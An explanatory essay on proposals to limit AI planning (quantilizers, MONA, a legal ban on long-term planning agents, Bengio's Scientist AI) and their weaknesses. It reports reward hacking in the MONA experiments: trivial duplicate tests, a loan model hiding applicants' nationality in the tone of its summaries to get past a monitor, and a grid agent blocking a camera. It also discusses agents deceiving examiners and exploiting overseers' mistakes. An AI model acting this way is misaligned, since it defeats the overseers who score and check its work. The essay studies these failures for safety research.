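Suppose that one in every 1,000 letters by the charity's human fundraisers invents a donor, and that these letters raise the most money. People then deceive donors this way 0.1% of the time, and a maximiser does it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses at random from the ten letters in every 1,000 that raise the most money. One of those ten is false, so it deceives donors 10% of the time, which is exactly the limit. The goal is the same in all three cases, and the harm grows with the strength of the search.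 But this depends on the false letters raising the most money. If they raised the least, the quantilizer would never send one, so it would deceive donors less often than the people it learned from.

The limit becomes useless when q is as small as the ordinary chance of disaster, because the limit is then 1 and no probability can exceed 1. It may be too weak long before that, since few people would accept a 10% chance of disaster. A larger q gives a better guarantee, but the same inequality also limits the chance of good results. The table assumes that ordinary behaviour causes a disaster with probability 0.001 and succeeds at some very hard task with probability 0.0001.

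| q | Chance of disaster, at most | Chance of success, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 (no protection) | 0.1 |

To give the system even a 10% chance of success, its designers would have to set q so low that the guarantee disappears. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well and want done somewhat better.

The guarantee also covers only one choice. If a system quantilizes each step of a five-step plan separately with q = 0.01, a particular sequence of steps can become 100⁵ (ten billion) times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. Designers can avoid this by treating the whole plan as one choice, but then they need a trustworthy description of the whole plans people carry out.

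A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers among the decision procedures in their work on retargetability, with a base distribution that gives every available outcome the same weight. That doesn't contradict Taylor's guarantee, which is reassuring only if the base distribution is nearly harmless. Drawing a plan at random from all the plans that would work, as in Bensinger's example, is close to using a quantilizer with a base distribution that nobody has reason to trust.

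### Rewarding steps by approval instead of results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider quantilizers hard to use because designers would struggle to choose q and the right distribution. Their own method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), restricts planning during training to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it.

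Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for whatever follows from it. If a break-in at step 3 leads to a high score at step 40, training strengthens the break-in. MONA gives an action credit only for

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing what the action actually led to. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It gains nothing from preparing a trick whose purpose the overseer can't see, even if the overseer wouldn't recognise it as a trick.

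Google DeepMind's researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI rater scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. One simple problem was to sort a list of numbers. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward than the other model but did much better on tests that the researchers had held back.

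In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each loan using only its summary. The researchers set the right answer to match the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and her nationality 100% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about that. The ordinarily trained model scored well above it, even though a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh applicant had a very low ratio of debt to income, and that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell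 sharply and the MONA model's barely changed.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for pushing in each of two boxes. This is the cleanest test of the claim because the researchers could set how many steps ahead the agent planned. When they lengthened this planning horizon and kept the reward the same, the agent blocked the camera more often. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could plan further ahead before it began to cheat. A planning horizon is therefore safe only if it is too short for the easiest way to cheat, and nobody knows what that length is in real tasks.

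Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the grid. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data they released and found that the network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases. The network trained with MONA cheated in none and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

### What MONA costs and where it fails

MONA restricts what training rewards, which isn't quite the same as restricting what a system can plan. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model may still pursue a multi-step trick if it is disposed to. They also found that MONA's benefit disappears if approval depends on results. In the loan office experiment, they based approval of each summary on the decision a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The model being trained soon learned to slant its summaries so that the separate model made the profitable decision.

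Single-step tricks also remain possible. A chatbot can earn approval by telling people what they want to hear, and the programming model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to every test. The researchers penalized long programs to discourage this. They argue for MONA on the grounds that people can detect single-step tricks more easily than multi-step ones, provided they keep each step small enough to judge.

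Filan (2025), who was sceptical of MONA, asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why it had produced good tests when a trivial test is just as correct as a thorough one. Lindner thought the AI rater probably had some preference for thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He said the team had never run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. He defended the rater as a fair stand-in for a person who can't judge tests perfectly but finds ten copies of one test odd. If he was right about the rater, MONA's success in that setting depended partly on a preference that nobody had deliberately put there.

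Filan also raised Ngo's objection that an overseer judges an action by imagining where it will lead, so a system can exploit her mistakes. For example, she may approve the first paragraph of an AI system's book because it makes her expect a bestseller, without realising that the finished book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that a very capable system might find ways to make a bad plan look good. But he argued that the plan would have to look at least as good as an honest one from its first step, and that the early steps of most tricks look strange.

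The same requirement makes the system less useful. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would be very unlikely to have approved of it in advance, so MONA would make such moves difficult or impossible to learn. MONA can still improve on imitating an expert. Farquhar and colleagues proved that it does at least as well as the expert if approval reflects how well the expert would do after each possible action. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they prefer better monitoring. They present it as preparation for systems whose tricks people could no longer detect.

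In the original MONA grid experiment, approval came from a perfect calculation, which no real overseer can supply. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer, because an agent that fails at most things will also fail to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

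### A ban on building strong long-term planners

MONA works only if developers choose to use it, and a competitor that rewards its system for results may get a more capable one. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, had already proposed a legal limit. They wrote that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

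"Regulating advanced artificial agents" (Cohen et al., 2024) argues that any sufficiently capable long-term planning agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not reinforcement learning produced it. The paper proposes a ban on building such agents, rather than testing them once they are built, on the grounds that tests are unlikely to reveal this danger. An agent that expects its examiners to stop it for behaving badly has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it.

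Researchers have caught Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving in tests. But the proposal concerns stronger planners, and we can infer little from these results about a system good enough to avoid detection.

A regulator would also have trouble deciding which systems the ban covers. METR's time horizon, the usual measure of long tasks, doesn't show how far ahead a system plans, and developers are training ordinary commercial products to finish longer and longer jobs. *Position* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI agents, suggests judging agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. An inspector could observe these sequences more easily than planning, but they are only a rough guide to it, because a program can autonomously make backups every night for ten years without planning anything.

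The ban would apply to planners with good goals as well as bad ones. Anyone who thinks, as Carlsmith does, that developers can give a capable planner safe motives will find it too broad, because it would rule out the research such systems could do over months or years. As long as nobody can verify a system's motives, Cohen and colleagues can reasonably answer that developers know whether they are training a system to pursue results over long periods, even if they can't tell what goals it will develop.

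### An AI system that explains but doesn't act

Bengio and colleagues would replace the agent with a *Scientist AI*, designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. They think its main uses would be to help scientists with research, judge whether another AI system's proposed action is too likely to cause harm, and help people build even smarter AI safely. They consider the last task particularly dangerous to give to agents.

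One proposed design keeps a planner's world model and removes its preferences about outcomes. To keep those preferences from returning, developers would train the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so it could never learn that an answer scored well because it changed something in the world. They could also restrict it to *counterfactual* questions, which are about situations that aren't real. If people ask whether a bank will fail and the system says yes, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. A system scored on accuracy might learn to favour such predictions. If people instead ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, the answer can't affect the outcome it predicts.

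Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The original paper proposes the idea and a research plan, but it reports no experiment like MONA's comparison of two trained systems. The evidence that such a system would be both safe and highly capable is therefore still mostly theoretical.

Users would also have to avoid making the Scientist AI part of an agent. If a user asks it which message would persuade an official to resign and then sends that message, the user supplies the preference and the action that the system lacks, as with any planner that only answers questions. This matters less when the Scientist AI checks an agent's actions, because its answers are then used only to block actions. But the agent is still a planner, and may look for harmful actions that the Scientist AI wrongly classifies as safe.

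### Whether planning can be removed

Yudkowsky's general objection to such proposals is that they try to remove what would make AI useful. Arbital warns that some of them may run into "an unresolvable safety-usefulness tradeoff". People want advanced AI because it could work out how to cure a disease or build a machine, which requires connecting actions with their results. The table for quantilizers shows this trade-off most clearly, since the same factor of 1/q limits both success and disaster.

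MONA suggests that the trade-off is not always so severe. In the programming experiment, the model with the restricted training did the real task better, because the other model gained nothing from looking ahead except a way to cheat. A restriction lowers performance only slightly when the best plans people can understand are nearly as good as the best plans of any kind. The loss grows as tasks depend more on plans like AlphaGo's famous move, whose value no human expert had foreseen.

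Yudkowsky also objects that planning may emerge in a system even if its designers tried to leave it out. Natural selection doesn't plan, but it selected so strongly for reproduction that it eventually produced people, who do. Training might likewise produce a planner because planners are good at whatever the training rewards. A system may also need to plan its own thinking, by choosing which question to consider next based on how useful the answer is likely to be.

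There is some small-scale evidence that a system can learn to plan without anyone having to build that ability in. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was first trained to predict text, chose its rhymes before writing the lines that led up to them. A Scientist AI trained to predict scientific papers might similarly learn to plan experiments, because those papers describe experiments that people planned.

But planning a rhyme or a calculation is much less worrying than planning what a reader will do next. A chess program that decides which moves to examine more closely is managing its own thinking, which gives it no reason to harm its opponent. For planning inside a Scientist AI to become dangerous in the way Yudkowsky fears, the system would also have to prefer some results outside itself and be able to bring them about through its answers. Training that never rewards an answer for its effects removes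 one source of such preferences. The objection gives good reason to doubt that developers can build a very capable system without any planning, but less reason to doubt that they can limit what the planning is about. Arbital describes the research as deeper and stranger than removing the planning, but doesn't call it hopeless.

### Harm from systems that do not plan

Even a perfect restriction on planning would leave other dangers. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had no strategy of its own and only carried out its part of an attack that people had spent years preparing. An AI system far more capable than Stuxnet could do far more damage in the same way if a government or criminal group gave it a goal and decided when to strike. This danger might also arrive sooner than the danger from an AI that plans independently, because it requires less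 of the AI.

Planning still happens in these cases, but a person does it instead of the machine. The cases count against the idea that AI is dangerous only when it plans, but that idea isn't part of the claim about misaligned goals. They do limit how much a ban on planning agents could improve safety. However, a person can direct only so many systems at once and has to communicate with accomplices, which leaves evidence for the police to find.

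Some systems cause harm without planning. A program that scores loan applications one at a time can unfairly reject thousands of people because of a biased pattern in old data, without predicting what will happen to any of them. MONA wouldn't help if the overseer shared that bias, and a quantilizer that started from the decisions of biased loan officers would reproduce their bias.

Removing a system's concern with consequences can even take away a protection. If someone asks how to make a virus more contagious, an assistant that considers the consequences of its answer may refuse because it predicts that the answer could help start an epidemic. A Scientist AI, which only reports what is true, has no such reason to refuse, so people would have to decide separately which questions it may answer and for whom.
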